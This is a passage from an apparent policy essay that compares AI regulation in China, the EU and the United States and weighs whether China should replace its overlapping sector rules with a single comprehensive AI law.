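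The European law applies earlier in a model's development. Developers must notify the Commission when a model reaches a set amount of training computation, whereas China's Interim Measures do not apply until someone offers the model to the public. China's approach is stricter about what chatbots tell users, but it does not address what a very capable model could do inside the laboratory.

The United States has no general AI law. In a 2025 research note, the Hong Kong Legislative Council described it as relying more on self-regulation and voluntary standards. That description is now out of date for the states, since California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models and Illinois followed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, a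 kind of outside check that the Algorithm Provisions lack.

Federal policy has moved against state regulation. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 for a single national framework, and the next month the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An order in June 2026 covered both innovation and safety in frontier AI, according to Merits & Tree. American developers therefore have to follow state laws that the federal government may be trying to overturn. Chinese developers face more rules, but the central government supports those rules.

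Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025), in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, compare the EU to a protective parent and the United States to a night watchman, and call the approach in China and Britain "partner-style" regulation. The label fits how the CAC rewrote its draft generative AI rules after hearing from companies, but it is less convincing for a regulator that can keep a chatbot off the market over its answers about politics.

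### Whether China needs one law

Supporters of separate rules usually argue that such rules let regulators learn. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) recommends "moving fast in small steps", because the wider effects of a new technology may take a decade to become clear. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (2025), by Wayne Wei Wang, Zhu and colleagues, finds some support for this in self-driving cars and finance, where regulators tested rules in local pilots before making them national standards.

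The drawback is that these rules overlap. A start-up whose social app has a personalised feed, for example, will already have filed the feed's algorithm. If it adds a chatbot, it needs another filing, a security assessment and testing under the generative AI standard, and it also has to follow the rules on labels and identity checks. If the chatbot acts as a romantic companion, the 2026 measures on AI companions apply as well. Each rule may be clear about who is responsible for what, but the start-up has to work out how they fit together, which is far easier for a company with Tencent's legal department. Wang's argument about clear responsibilities therefore works better for the PIPL, a single law, than for these rules.

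Scholars at Zhejiang University published a proposed AI law in October 2026. Caixin reports that it responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance, too many procedures before launch and the burden on smaller firms. A single law would not remove all the overlap. In Europe, the same start-up would have to follow the GDPR and the Digital Services Act as well as the AI Act.

Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) argue in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* that China should borrow selectively from Europe. They want a law that sets out general principles and then rules for particular uses, with controls that regulators adjust to the setting. They also warn against treating every problem as a security issue, which they think would hurt the industry.

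The government has been slow to decide on a comprehensive AI law. In 2023 The China Project expected a first draft in late 2024. In May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, planned to speed up comprehensive legislation on AI, but the legislature's plan for the year included only a possible review of a bill, if one was ready. On 4 November Caixin reported another promise to speed up the work.

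Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended the delay in a Legal Daily interview, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). Zhi thinks China should keep making narrow rules until lawmakers understand the technology and its uses well enough to write a general law. But Zhi would also move algorithm filing, transparency and security assessments into higher-ranking law when the time is right, to give them more authority. That would matter to large platforms because a Chinese ministry acting on its own can generally set fines of no more than 100,000 yuan, while a national law could set fines large enough to affect a company of Tencent's size.
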